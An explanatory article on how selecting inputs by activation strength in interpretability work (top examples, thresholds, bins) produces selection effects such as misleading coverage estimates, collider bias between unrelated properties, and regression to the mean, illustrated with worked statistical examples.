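# Selection effects from conditioning on activation strength in interpretability analyses

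## What does it mean to select data by activation strength?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network works internally. Training sets the billions of numbers that make up a large language model, so its developers cannot simply read off what any given part does. The simplest way to find out is to run the network on a large collection of data, pick out the inputs on which the part responds most strongly, and look for what they have in common. These inputs are a selected sample, which can differ from the full data in misleading ways that statisticians call selection effects. A doctor who sees only hospital patients will misjudge how severe a disease usually is among people outside the hospital. Similarly, someone who looks only at a part's strongest responses may misjudge how it usually responds.

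### Units, activations and latents

A unit is any part of a network that gives one number for each input, and that number is the unit's activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" in this broad sense, which covers both single neurons and directions, which are weighted sums of many neurons. Language models process text as tokens (words or fragments of words), so a unit gives one number per token. Researchers often use the highest of these numbers as the unit's activation for a whole passage.

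Neurons turned out to be awkward things to study, because many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the leading hypothesis: a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, so long as each one is rarely active. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the popular response. An SAE is a small network that rewrites one of the model's internal vectors, *v*, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

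*v* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … , where *fᵢ* = max(0, *wᵢ* · *v* + *cᵢ*)

The *dᵢ* are the learned directions, *b* is a constant vector, and the activation *fᵢ* is the amount of *dᵢ* in the sum. The SAE is trained to reconstruct accurately while keeping most of the *fᵢ* at zero on any given token. Each unit of the SAE is called a latent. Many papers call it a "feature", but Sharkey and colleagues note that people use that word for several different ideas.

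A hypothetical latent has a high activation on a passage about grinding beans for espresso, a lower one on a passage about a café, and zero on almost everything else, so it seems to respond to coffee.

### From activations to an explanation

To conclude that a latent seems to respond to coffee, a researcher runs the model on, say, a million short passages and records the latent's activation on each. The researcher sorts the passages by activation, reads the top 20, and sees that they all mention coffee. The researcher then writes an explanation, which is a short description of the inputs on which the latent activates. "Mentions coffee" is a property, meaning something that is true or false of each passage.

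People read each unit's top-activating excerpts and wrote explanations by hand until there were too many units. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to do both for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the details of the procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from the five excerpts with the highest activations, which is one excerpt in 12,000. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on unseen text, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

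OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, roughly one in 300, and said that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. It interpreted a score of 0.8 to mean that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a claim about data selected by activation strength.

Researchers have since moved from neurons to latents, but this is still the usual procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluations of SAE interpretability rely on it. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), the explaining model receives a list of documents ordered from most to least strongly activating and is prompted for a one-sentence summary. In one arm of the comparison in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), the explainer gets the 16 text windows with the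 strongest activations, one per document. For images, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes explanation from the top *k* images as the existing approach.

### Why not read a random sample?

Most latents are silent on nearly all text. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model of its day, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Simple division then puts the average latent of the smallest SAE at no more than one token in 3,500, and that of the largest at no more than one in 110,000. (The second figure includes many dead latents: 65% of the largest SAE's latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.)

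Suppose the coffee latent is active on 100 of the million passages. A random sample of 1,000 passages would contain 0.1 active passages on average, and about nine in ten such samples would contain none. Someone reading passages at random would have to read about 200,000 to find 20 active ones. Sorting the passages by activation finds them in one automated pass.

Even a large corpus can contain too few active examples of some latents. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, kept only latents that had at least 15 active examples in two million tokens and still fired on shortened versions of those examples. Together, the two filters removed 79% of the latents in million-latent SAEs. Van der Ben and colleagues, using corpora of 10,000 short sequences, drew 2,000 candidate latents from one model to get about 250 active ones.

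Some latents are active often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) concerns latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and for those a modest random sample would be enough. But *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark built on hand-picked latents, excludes any latent active more than 2% of the time as extremely common, which suggests that most latents are active less often than that.

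### Three selection rules

Write *a*(*x*) for the activation of a unit on input *x*. Selecting by activation means keeping *x* only if some event *S* occurs, where *S* depends on *a*(*x*). Three versions of *S* cover nearly all practice:

- **Top *k*:** *a*(*x*) is among the *k* highest activations in the dataset. The inputs that qualify are the unit's top examples.
- **Threshold:** *a*(*x*) is greater than some value *t*.
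- **Bins:** *a*(*x*) lies within a given range or quantile. The inputs that qualify form an activation bin.

Any average over the kept inputs estimates a conditional quantity. If *g*(*x*) is something measured on each input, such as 1 for a mention of coffee and 0 otherwise, the selected sample gives E[*g* | *S*], while the full data gives E[*g*]. The difference has an exact form:

E[*g* | *S*] − E[*g*] = Cov(*g*, 1_S) / P(*S*)

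Here 1_S equals 1 for kept inputs and 0 for the rest. The two averages agree only when *g* is uncorrelated with being kept. Since P(*S*) is tiny for a rare latent, even a small covariance can produce a large difference. For the coffee latent, the researcher wants to find this difference, but it becomes a problem when someone uses E[*g* | *S*] to answer a question about the whole corpus.

Top *k* selects a more extreme sample as the corpus grows. The top 20 passages for the coffee latent are the strongest fifth of its 100 active cases. In a corpus ten times as large, the top 20 would be the strongest fiftieth, and the explanation might change even though the latent had not.

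A threshold avoids this problem. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) set *t* = 0, so every nonzero activation counts as active, however weak. Oikarinen and colleagues use a stricter definition, counting only activations within a chosen top percentage. Figures for "active inputs" from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

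Sampling from bins of activation strength includes weaker activations as well as strong ones. The pipeline in *DECODE* (2026) divides a latent's active examples into four quantiles by strength and draws five from each. Because quantile bins hold equal numbers of inputs, drawing equally from each gives a representative sample of the active cases. Drawing equally from bins of equal width would overrepresent the ranges that hold few inputs, which for many units are the strong ones.

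Researchers also mix the rules. Tian and colleagues take ten top examples and five more that they draw with weights proportional to activation.

None of these samples contains inputs on which the latent was inactive, which limits what they can be used to measure. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split each latent's activation into contributions from separate subnetworks of the model, some of which raise the activation and some of which lower it. If a negative contribution is strong enough to switch the latent off, that input is not recorded, so the recorded negative contributions are systematically too weak. They dropped negative contributions from the analysis for this reason.

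### Choosing inputs and choosing units

Activations can be arranged in a grid with one row per input and one column per unit. The rules above select rows using a fixed column, the coffee latent. Researchers also do the reverse, selecting columns using a fixed set of rows. To find where a model represents coffee, they might run it on 500 coffee passages and pick, from a million latents, the one that best separates those passages from other text. Klotz and colleagues do this with annotated images, choosing the latent that best matches each annotated attribute.

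Choosing rows distorts the picture of what one unit does, while choosing columns distorts the estimate of how good the chosen unit is, since the best of a million candidates will look good partly by luck. Many studies do both when they pick a promising latent and then read its top examples.

### Coverage, firing rate and effect

If the twenty passages that most strongly activate a latent are all about coffee, they can suggest three separate conclusions: that the text mentions coffee when the latent is active, that the latent is active when the text mentions coffee, and that the model uses the latent to deal with coffee, so changing its activation would change what the model writes about coffee.

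*Coverage* is the share of active inputs that have the property, P(property given active). *Firing rate on the property* is the share of inputs with the property that activate the unit, P(active given property). Here are invented counts for the coffee latent, in passages:

| | Mentions coffee | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Latent silent | 9,902 | 989,998 | 999,900 |
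| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Coverage is 98/100, or 0.98. The firing rate on coffee is 98/10,000, or just under 0.01, so the latent misses about 99% of the coffee passages. Perhaps it fires only on passages where someone spills coffee on a keyboard, and the person who read the top examples noticed the coffee but overlooked the keyboards.

Bayes' rule links the two quantities:

P(active given property) = P(property given active) × P(active) / P(property)

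With the counts above, that is 0.98 × 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.0098. Coverage cannot exceed 1, so the firing rate cannot exceed P(active) / P(property), which is 0.01 here. A latent that is active on only 100 passages therefore cannot detect coffee in a corpus with 10,000 coffee passages, even if every one of its top examples is about coffee. This limit cannot be calculated from the top examples alone, because they contain neither base rate.

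An explanation can also be too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that activates on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" and the correct explanation, "pet", both have a coverage of 1, and only their firing rates differ (0.5 for "animal" and 1 for "pet"). "Dog" is too narrow, with a firing rate of 1 but a coverage of 0.67. Yet they say that perhaps the most common way to evaluate an explanation is to show people strongly activating inputs and ask whether the explanation fits, which measures only coverage.

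Gaps as wide as the invented one in the table look uncommon among real latents on a test by Tian and colleagues. They had a language model write new texts imitating each latent's active examples, then checked whether the latent fired on them. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The test is lenient, though, because the new texts resemble the active examples. Close imitations of the keyboard accidents would probably still contain keyboards, whereas "mentions coffee" covers every coffee passage.

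The names for these quantities are inconsistent across papers. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the explanation as a prediction and the unit's activity as the truth. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, and Klotz and colleagues treat the latent as a detector and the property as the truth, which swaps precision and recall.

| Source | Name for coverage | Name for firing rate on the property |
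|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | precision | recall |
| Klotz and colleagues | precision | recall |
| Templeton and colleagues | specificity | sensitivity |

The term "specificity" can also mislead, since in medical statistics it means the share of negative cases that test negative. The coffee latent would score almost 1 on that measure too, simply because it is inactive nearly all the time.

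Neither quantity shows what the model does with the latent. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It could be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences, and its top examples would look the same either way. Reviews sometimes conflate how strongly a neuron activates with how much it affects the output. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, write that high activations correspond to a higher impact on later layers and the output. That may well be true of many neurons, but a list of activations can't establish it. Templeton and colleagues treated influence on behavior as a separate claim and tested it by setting a latent's activation by hand and reading what the model then wrote.

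## Why can selection make unrelated properties look related?

Reading only top examples can also make unrelated properties look related. Suppose a latent's strongest passages are about coffee or keyboards, but hardly ever both. This pattern can appear even when the two subjects are unrelated in the corpus, as long as each raises the activation and the researcher reads only passages where it is high. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that people who write about coffee tend not to write about keyboards. Statisticians use the term collider bias for an association between two causes that appears because the sample was selected on their common effect.

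### Berkson's hospital patients

Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, gave the classic account in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). Two diseases that are unrelated in the population can be associated among hospital patients if each disease affects the chance of admission. (The idea is older than its usual name. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with an early version in 1921.)

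Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, rework some of Berkson's figures. In a population of 10 million, 1% have diabetes and 3% have cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder. The diseases are independent, so cholecystitis is equally common among people with and without diabetes. The hospital's patients look different:

| Hospital patients | Cholecystitis | No cholecystitis | Share with cholecystitis |
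|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 28 | 548 | 4.9% |
| No diabetes | 1,326 | 39,036 | 3.3% |

Anyone who had only the hospital's records would suspect that diabetes raises the risk of gallbladder disease by about half.

Textbooks usually describe the opposite result. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, explain that if either disease is enough for admission, finding one disease in a patient makes the other less likely, because the first already explains why the patient was admitted. This is called "explaining away". It fits a claim about autopsies from the 1950s, in which a professor reported that arteriosclerosis and cancer were negatively correlated among the dead. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* recounts how its author and the physician Willem van der Linden built a numerical example in which different death risks alone produced this correlation. Selection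 can therefore produce a correlation of either sign, and the rule below gives the condition for each.

The causal diagram is the same for patients and for passages:

property A → activation ← property B

activation → kept in the sample

Each arrow points from a cause to its effect. The activation is a "collider" because two arrows meet at it. Whether an example is kept depends on its activation, and Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) point out in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* that selecting on a consequence of a common effect also creates an association between its causes. The diagram therefore applies whether examples are selected by top activations, a threshold or an activation bin.

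### A unit that fires on either property

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 passages, 10% mention coffee and 10% mention keyboards, independently of each other. A unit fires on any passage that mentions at least one of them.

| Passage mentions | Passages | Unit fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 100 |
| Coffee only | 900 | 900 |
| Keyboards only | 900 | 900 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 0 |

In the full set, keyboards appear in 10% of the passages with coffee (100 of 1,000) and 10% of those without (900 of 9,000). Among the 1,900 passages on which the unit fires, keyboards still appear in 10% of those with coffee, but in all of those without. This difference arises because selection removed the 8,100 passages with neither property, so the only passages left without coffee are those with keyboards.

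The firing passages show that either property is enough to activate the unit, but it is a mistake to treat the same pattern as a fact about the corpus or about how the model relates coffee to keyboards.

### When the association is negative, positive or absent

Real units miss some cases and fire on others for no obvious reason. Let *p*₁₁ be the probability that the unit fires when both properties are present, *p*₁₀ when only A is, *p*₀₁ when only B is, and *p*₀₀ when neither is. Let *n*₁₁, *n*₁₀, *n*₀₁ and *n*₀₀ be the numbers of inputs of each kind. The unit fires on about *n*₁₁*p*₁₁ inputs with both properties, and likewise for the other three kinds.

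The odds ratio measures the association. It is the odds of B among inputs with A, divided by the odds of B among inputs without A, and it equals 1 when there is no association. Among firing inputs it is

OR(firing) = (*n*₁₁*p*₁₁ × *n*₀₀*p*₀₀) / (*n*₁₀*p*₁₀ × *n*₀₁*p*₀₁) = OR(all) × *p*₁₁*p*₀₀ / (*p*₁₀*p*₀₁)

If A and B are independent, OR(all) is 1, so the odds ratio among firing inputs is *p*₁₁*p*₀₀ / (*p*₁₀*p*₀₁), regardless of how common the properties are. In the either-or example, *p*₀₀ is 0, so the odds ratio is 0, which is the strongest possible negative association.

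The sign depends on whether the effects of A and B on firing multiply. Suppose the unit fires on 1% of inputs with neither property and 5% of inputs with exactly one. Each property alone then makes firing five times as likely, and if the effects multiply, both together make it 25 times as likely. In the table, each property occurs in 10% of inputs and only *p*₁₁ varies.

| Firing probability with both | Odds ratio among firing inputs | Share with B, given A | Share with B, given no A |
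|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.36 | 17% | 36% |
| 25% | 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 67% | 36% |

At 9% the effects add, and the association is negative. At 90% the unit nearly requires both properties to fire, as a detector of coffee spilled on keyboards would, and the association is positive. At 25% there is no association, although B is still more than three times as common among firing inputs as in the corpus, so selection can change how common each property is without making them associated.

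Berkson's figures follow the same rule. Compared with people who had neither disease, those with diabetes alone were 1.39 times as likely to be in the hospital sample, and those with cholecystitis alone were 1.10 times as likely. If these effects multiplied, people with both diseases would have been 1.53 times as likely to be in the sample, but they were 2.30 times as likely. Dividing 2.30 by 1.53 gives the spurious odds ratio of 1.5.

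Silent inputs are a selected sample too. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if two unrelated properties each raise the chance of firing, whether or not the other is present, they must be negatively associated among the firing inputs, the silent inputs, or both. With *p*₁₁ at 90%, the odds ratio among silent inputs is 0.11. If one property raises the chance of firing and the other lowers it, they must be positively associated in at least one of the two groups.

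Nguyen and colleagues note that the rule also holds when A and B really are associated. If the true odds ratio is 2 and the effects on firing add, as in the 9% row, the odds ratio among firing inputs is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, so a real positive association appears negative.

In a network, a latent's activation comes from a weighted sum, so it's natural to suppose that two unrelated properties contribute to it additively. Suppose each property adds 1, everything else adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the latent fires when the total passes 3. It then fires on 0.13% of inputs with neither property, 2.3% with one and 16% with both. Adding the first property makes firing 17 times as likely, but adding the second multiplies that by only 7, because the tail of a normal distribution falls off increasingly steeply. Among inputs where the latent fires, the odds ratio between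 the two properties is therefore 0.41.

The sign of the association depends on the tail of the noise. If the noise had an exponential tail, each property would multiply the chance of firing by the same factor whether or not the other was present, and there would be no association. With a heavier tail, such as a power law, the association would be positive. So a negative association is only a reasonable default guess for a unit that adds up evidence.

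### Properties that come in degrees

Many causes of an activation are matters of degree, such as how formal a passage is. A standard model for this is

*a* = *wᵤu* + *wᵥv* + *wₑe*

where *u*, *v* and *e* are independent standard normal variables and the squared weights sum to 1, so that *a* is standard normal too. Here *u* and *v* are the two properties and *e* is everything else.

To find what selection on *a* does, split each property into a part that *a* predicts and a remainder: *u* = *wᵤa* + *rᵤ* and *v* = *wᵥa* + *rᵥ*. The remainders are independent of *a*. Since *u* and *v* have zero covariance overall, the remainders must have covariance −*wᵤwᵥ*, to cancel the +*wᵤwᵥ* that comes from the shared *a*. Selecting on *a* leaves the remainders as they were and changes only the variance of *a*. For any selection rule *S* that depends only on *a*,

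Cov(*u*, *v* | *S*) = −*wᵤwᵥ* × (1 − Var(*a* | *S*))

When *S* keeps every input above a threshold *t*, the variance of *a* falls from 1 to 1 − *d*(*t*), where *d*(*t*) = *m*(*m* − *t*) and *m* is the mean of *a* among the kept inputs. The covariance is then −*wᵤwᵥd*(*t*). By the same argument, the variance of *u* falls to 1 − *wᵤ*²*d*(*t*) and that of *v* to 1 − *wᵥ*²*d*(*t*), so

Corr(*u*, *v* | *a* > *t*) = −*wᵤwᵥd*(*t*) / √[(1 − *wᵤ*²*d*(*t*))(1 − *wᵥ*²*d*(*t*))]

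For the top 5% of inputs, *t* is 1.64, *m* is 2.06 and *d*(*t*) is 0.86. For the top 1%, *d*(*t*) is 0.90. The table gives the correlations when *u* and *v* have equal positive weights. Its last column is for inputs that all have the same activation.

| Share of the variance of *a* due to *u* and *v* together | Top 5% | Top 1% | One exact activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.76 | −0.82 | −1 |
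| 50% | −0.27 | −0.29 | −0.33 |
| 20% | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.11 |

The distortion is severe when two properties account for nearly all of the activation, and it shrinks quickly as other causes contribute. If a unit has dozens of small causes, the correlation between any two of them will be only slightly distorted. If one weight is negative, so that *v* lowers the activation, the correlation has the same size but is positive, because a strongly activating input with a lot of *v* must also have more *u* to offset it.

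Two properties can both be well above their normal levels among the top examples and still be negatively correlated there. With equal weights and no third part, *u* and *v* each average about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the top 5%, but the passages strongest in one tend to be weaker in the other.

### Narrow bins distort more than open tails

A narrow activation bin distorts associations between the causes more than an open tail does, even though it looks like a careful choice because the unit responds about equally to every input in it. The covariance formula depends on the variance of *a* among the kept inputs, and a narrow bin brings that variance close to zero. When *u* and *v* are the only causes and *a* is fixed, knowing *u* determines *v* exactly, so their correlation is −1.

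Selection can distort the correlation even in wide bins and at moderate activations. Suppose a researcher sorts all inputs into four equal bins by activation, which depends only on *u* and *v*, in equal measure. The correlation between *u* and *v* is −0.61 in the top bin and −0.93 in each of the two middle bins. The distortion is smaller in the top bin because the bin has no upper limit, so activation varies more within it. Matching two groups of inputs on activation creates the same problem. Pooling equal numbers of inputs from all four bins removes the distortion because the sample is representative again. If the researcher sorted only the active inputs, though, pooling does not remove any association created by excluding the inactive ones.

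If a unit can take negative values, an analysis can also show the inputs with its highest and lowest activations together. This selection makes the variance of *a* larger than in the full data, so the correlation given by the formula becomes positive. If *u* and *v* are again the only causes of *a* and contribute equally, their correlation in the top 5% and bottom 5% combined is +0.63. The same two unrelated properties would therefore look negatively correlated among the top examples and positively correlated when both extremes are shown.

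*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) uses examples with intermediate activations, which top examples leave out, to find where a model may entangle other factors with its class labels. But these examples are still a selected sample, so researchers need to check any association they find there against the full data before attributing it to the model.

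### Counting co-occurrences

Whether two properties look related depends on the baseline as much as on the sample. In the either-or example, coffee and keyboards appear together in 5.3% of the firing passages but only 1% of the corpus, so they look positively associated when the corpus is the baseline. However, each appears in 53% of the firing passages, so if they were independent within those passages, they would appear together in 28% of them. Against that baseline, they look negatively associated.

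Current measures of co-occurrence give different answers here. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searches for pairs of latents whose labels are dissimilar but which occur in the same documents. Its preferred measure, normalized pointwise mutual information, compares co-occurrence with chance on a scale from −1 to 1. An alternative is the larger of P(A given B) and P(B given A), which does not adjust for how frequent each latent is. In the coffee and keyboard example, restricting the data to passages on which the unit fires would lower the preferred measure from 0 to −0.56. The alternative would stay at 10%, but only because this unit fires on every coffee or keyboard passage.

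Correlations between units have the same weakness when a researcher computes them only on tokens where a third unit fires. If two latents in an earlier layer both feed that unit, they play the roles of *u* and *v*, and a negative correlation between them may come entirely from the restriction. Dropping tokens where one of the two correlated latents is silent can also mislead. *SharedSAE* (2026), which correlates one latent's activations across different language models, keeps tokens where either model gives zero. Dropping them would hide real disagreements, where the latent fires in one model but not in the other.

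Some negative associations come from the autoencoder rather than the analyst's selection. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that whether one latent fires therefore depends on all the others. Latents that compete this way can be negatively associated even in the full data.

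Sparse autoencoders also tend to merge properties that were already associated. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained them on artificial data with five known features, one of which was correlated with each of the other four. When the SAE could use only 1.8 latents per input on average, where 2 were needed, the latents for those four features each absorbed some of the feature they were correlated with. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) similarly derives that merging two concepts into one latent is advantageous when they occur together often enough. For latents like these, OR(all) is probably well above 1, and the main danger is that selection hides or reverses a real association.

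### How confounding differs

Confounding also produces misleading associations, but it does so through a common cause, as Hernán and colleagues define it. Smokers are more likely to carry matches and to get lung cancer, so carrying matches is associated with lung cancer even though it doesn't cause it. In text, the common cause might be the kind of document. If posts about office life often mention both coffee and keyboards, the two will be associated across the whole corpus.

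Hardt and Recht explain that controlling for a common cause removes the association it produced, while controlling for a common effect creates one. It therefore helps to compare office posts only with other office posts, but it is harmful to compare passages only with others of similar activation. In simple cases, we can distinguish confounding from collider bias by checking the full data, where only the association from confounding appears.

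Selection bias and confounding can occur together. Fenton (2020), in *Why most studies into COVID19 risk factors may be producing flawed conclusions*, built a model in which stress raises the risk of severe COVID-19, while healthcare work affects stress, infection and the chance of getting a test. Among tested people, 10.6% of those under stress had severe COVID-19, against 15.9% of the others, so a harmful factor looked protective. To recover the true effect, Fenton had to remove the selection on testing and also break the link between healthcare work and stress. Document type could cause both problems for a unit if it affected which properties appeared and also raised the activation directly.

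Confounding is the better documented problem in networks. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examined a statistic meant to show which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, are responsible for social bias. It found that the statistic depended mostly on which prompt was used. The paper also tested whether response length was a confounder. The correlations overwhelmingly suggested that it was, but an intervention ruled it out.

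### When selection does no harm

If only one of the two properties affects firing, firing is not a collider. For example, if B has no effect, *p*₁₁ equals *p*₁₀ and *p*₀₁ equals *p*₀₀, so the odds ratio is the same among firing inputs as in the full data. The odds ratio is also unbiased when both properties affect firing but their effects multiply, as in the 25% row above.

Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, extend this beyond yes-or-no properties. They model the logarithm of the selection probability as

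log P(selected) = *δ*₀ + *δ*₁*x* + *δ*₂*y* + *δ*₃*xy*

where *δ*₃ is zero if the effects multiply. Selection shifts the slope in a logistic regression of *y* on *x* by exactly *δ*₃, and likewise in a Poisson regression, which is the usual model for counts. For a continuous *y* with normal errors of variance *σ*², it shifts the slope by *δ*₃*σ*². The risk ratio, P(*y* given *x*) divided by P(*y* given not *x*), is less safe. If *x* and *y* are truly associated, it can be biased even when *δ*₃ is zero. In simulations with a yes-or-no *x*, the fitted value of *δ*₃ still tracked the size of the bias when the true selection rule had a different form. A researcher who has the activations for the full data could therefore estimate *δ*₃ directly, though at that point it would be simpler to compute the association on the full data.

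A selected sample is also fine for questions about itself. Active inputs, for example, are the right place to measure coverage.

### Has anyone measured it in a network?

Real networks contain units with the right structure. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens and found some that resemble logical gates. One latent for the word "currently" fires at least 99.9% of the time when either of two earlier latents fires. Another, for mentions of Estonia, almost never fires unless an earlier latent for Baltic places and one for place names are both active.

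For the "currently" latent, *p*₁₁, *p*₁₀ and *p*₀₁ should all be close to 1, provided that the two earlier latents don't nearly always fire together. By the rule for odds ratios, studying the earlier latents only where the later one fires would then multiply their odds ratio by roughly *p*₀₀, the rate at which the later latent fires when both are silent. If that rate were one token in 1,000, the odds ratio would shrink about a thousandfold. For the Estonia latent, both earlier latents are active on at least 99.8% of the tokens where it fires, which leaves almost no variation from which to compute an association.

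Balcells and colleagues did not make that comparison. They also describe their links as correlational. Ablating an earlier latent often, but not always, confirmed that it influenced the later one. Collider bias from selecting on activation follows from probability theory, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of it in a real network, so its typical size in practice is unknown.

The closest measurement concerns a different kind of selection. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, edited steps in language models' written reasoning on arithmetic problems and checked whether the final answer changed as it should. Some published evaluations include only problems the model answered correctly. In the main run of 1,000 cases on GLM-5.3, that restriction raised the score by 7.4 percentage points. It also raised the score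 in three other model deployments.

Pan and Pan identified problem difficulty as a common cause that could explain part of the gap, since harder problems tend to produce more wrong answers and fewer appropriate changes. Differences in the number of operations, their proxy for difficulty, accounted for 42.8% of the gap in the main run, and the rest is unexplained. Correctness could also contribute as a collider. A model can reach a correct answer either by using its written reasoning or by taking a shortcut, so keeping only correct answers would link the two. Pan and Pan could derive this effect but not observe it in the main runs, because their detector found no shortcuts in them.

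## Why do strong activations weaken on a second test?

Selecting on activation also exaggerates how strongly a unit responds to a kind of input. Suppose a researcher paraphrases the passages that most strongly activate the coffee latent and runs the model on the paraphrases. The activations will usually be lower, even if every paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme value to be less extreme on a second, imperfectly correlated measure.

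*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) gives an example from health insurance. For each of three chronic illnesses, the most expensive fifth of members with the illness cost an average of $20,000 to $27,000 in one year and $7,000 to $10,000 in the next, even though no program for those illnesses was running. An insurer that had enrolled these members in a new program would have credited the program with the savings.

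### How large is the fall?

Write *z*₁ for the activation on the original and *z*₂ for the activation on the paraphrase, each standardized to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are jointly normal with correlation *r*, then

E[*z*₂ | *z*₁] = *r* × *z*₁

The same factor applies to the average of any group selected on *z*₁. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. If activations on originals and paraphrases correlate at 0.7, the paraphrases of those top examples average 0.7 × 2.67 = 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Only about 27% of them would be in the top 1% of paraphrases.

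Of the original 2.67, 1.87 comes from what the passage and its paraphrase share, and the other 0.80 comes from the passage's particular wording. Selecting for strong activation favored passages whose wording happened to raise it. Nobody selected the paraphrase for its wording, so on average its wording adds nothing.

The formula also works in reverse. If the researcher starts with the top 1% of paraphrases, the originals average 1.87. Comparing the two directions is an easy way to check whether rewriting lowers activations in general. If it did, activations would fall more from originals to paraphrases than from paraphrases to originals.

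A researcher has to measure the correlation across the full range of inputs. Within the top 1% it would be about 0.29, because the first activations hardly vary there, and using that figure would greatly overestimate the fall. Linden also suggests selecting on the average of several first measurements. If the researcher ranked passages by their average activation over four wordings, the top 1% would average 2.35 on those wordings and 2.12 on a fifth, a fall of 10% instead of 30%.

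### Doesn't a fixed model always give the same activation?

A model with fixed weights gives the same activation every time it reads the same input, unlike a patient's blood pressure, which varies from minute to minute. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) explains that a measure with no measurement error has a reliability of 1, so the observed value is the true one. Running the top examples through the model again would therefore give 2.67, with no regression to the mean.

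Strong activations weaken only when the second measure differs from the first, as with a paraphrase or a new context. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, recorded which latents were active on a noun in a short sentence, then put one to five adjectives before it, changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel", for example. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun became inactive. Of the lost latents that had been detectable in earlier layers, about 80% had scores near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative scores. Those near zero had weakened without being actively suppressed. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that changing the context around a prompt altered the set of active latents more than small local edits did.

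A retrained autoencoder is a harsher test, because a latent may have no counterpart in it. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show theoretically that separate training runs are likely to produce different sets of directions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reviews research finding that the latents that fail to recur carry little of the signal needed for reconstruction, so they may not matter much. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that latents with large ablation effects often depend on the random seed used in training, so selecting latents for a large effect doesn't reliably exclude those that fail to recur.

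The second measure can also be the unit's effect on the model's output. If activation and effect correlated at 0.3, the top 1% of activations would have effects averaging only 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean.

### When most activations are zero

The normal distribution poorly describes a latent that is inactive on almost every passage. If the coffee latent is active on 100 passages in a million and has the same activation on each, those activations are 100 standard deviations above the mean.

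The formula still holds for a latent that is simply on or off. If it is active on a share *p* of the originals and the same share of the paraphrases, then

P(active on paraphrase given active on original) = *p* + *r*(1 − *p*)

When *p* is tiny, the share of active passages that stay active is almost exactly *r*. With a correlation of 0.7, about 70% stay active and the rest drop to zero.

Most latents also vary in strength when they fire, so the average drop in activation includes both examples where the latent stops firing and examples where it fires more weakly. Suppose a latent's top examples have an average activation of 10, and it fires on 85% of their paraphrases with an average activation of 8. The average over all the paraphrases is 6.8. Averaging only the paraphrases where the latent fires gives 8, but this selects on activation a second time and hides part of the drop.

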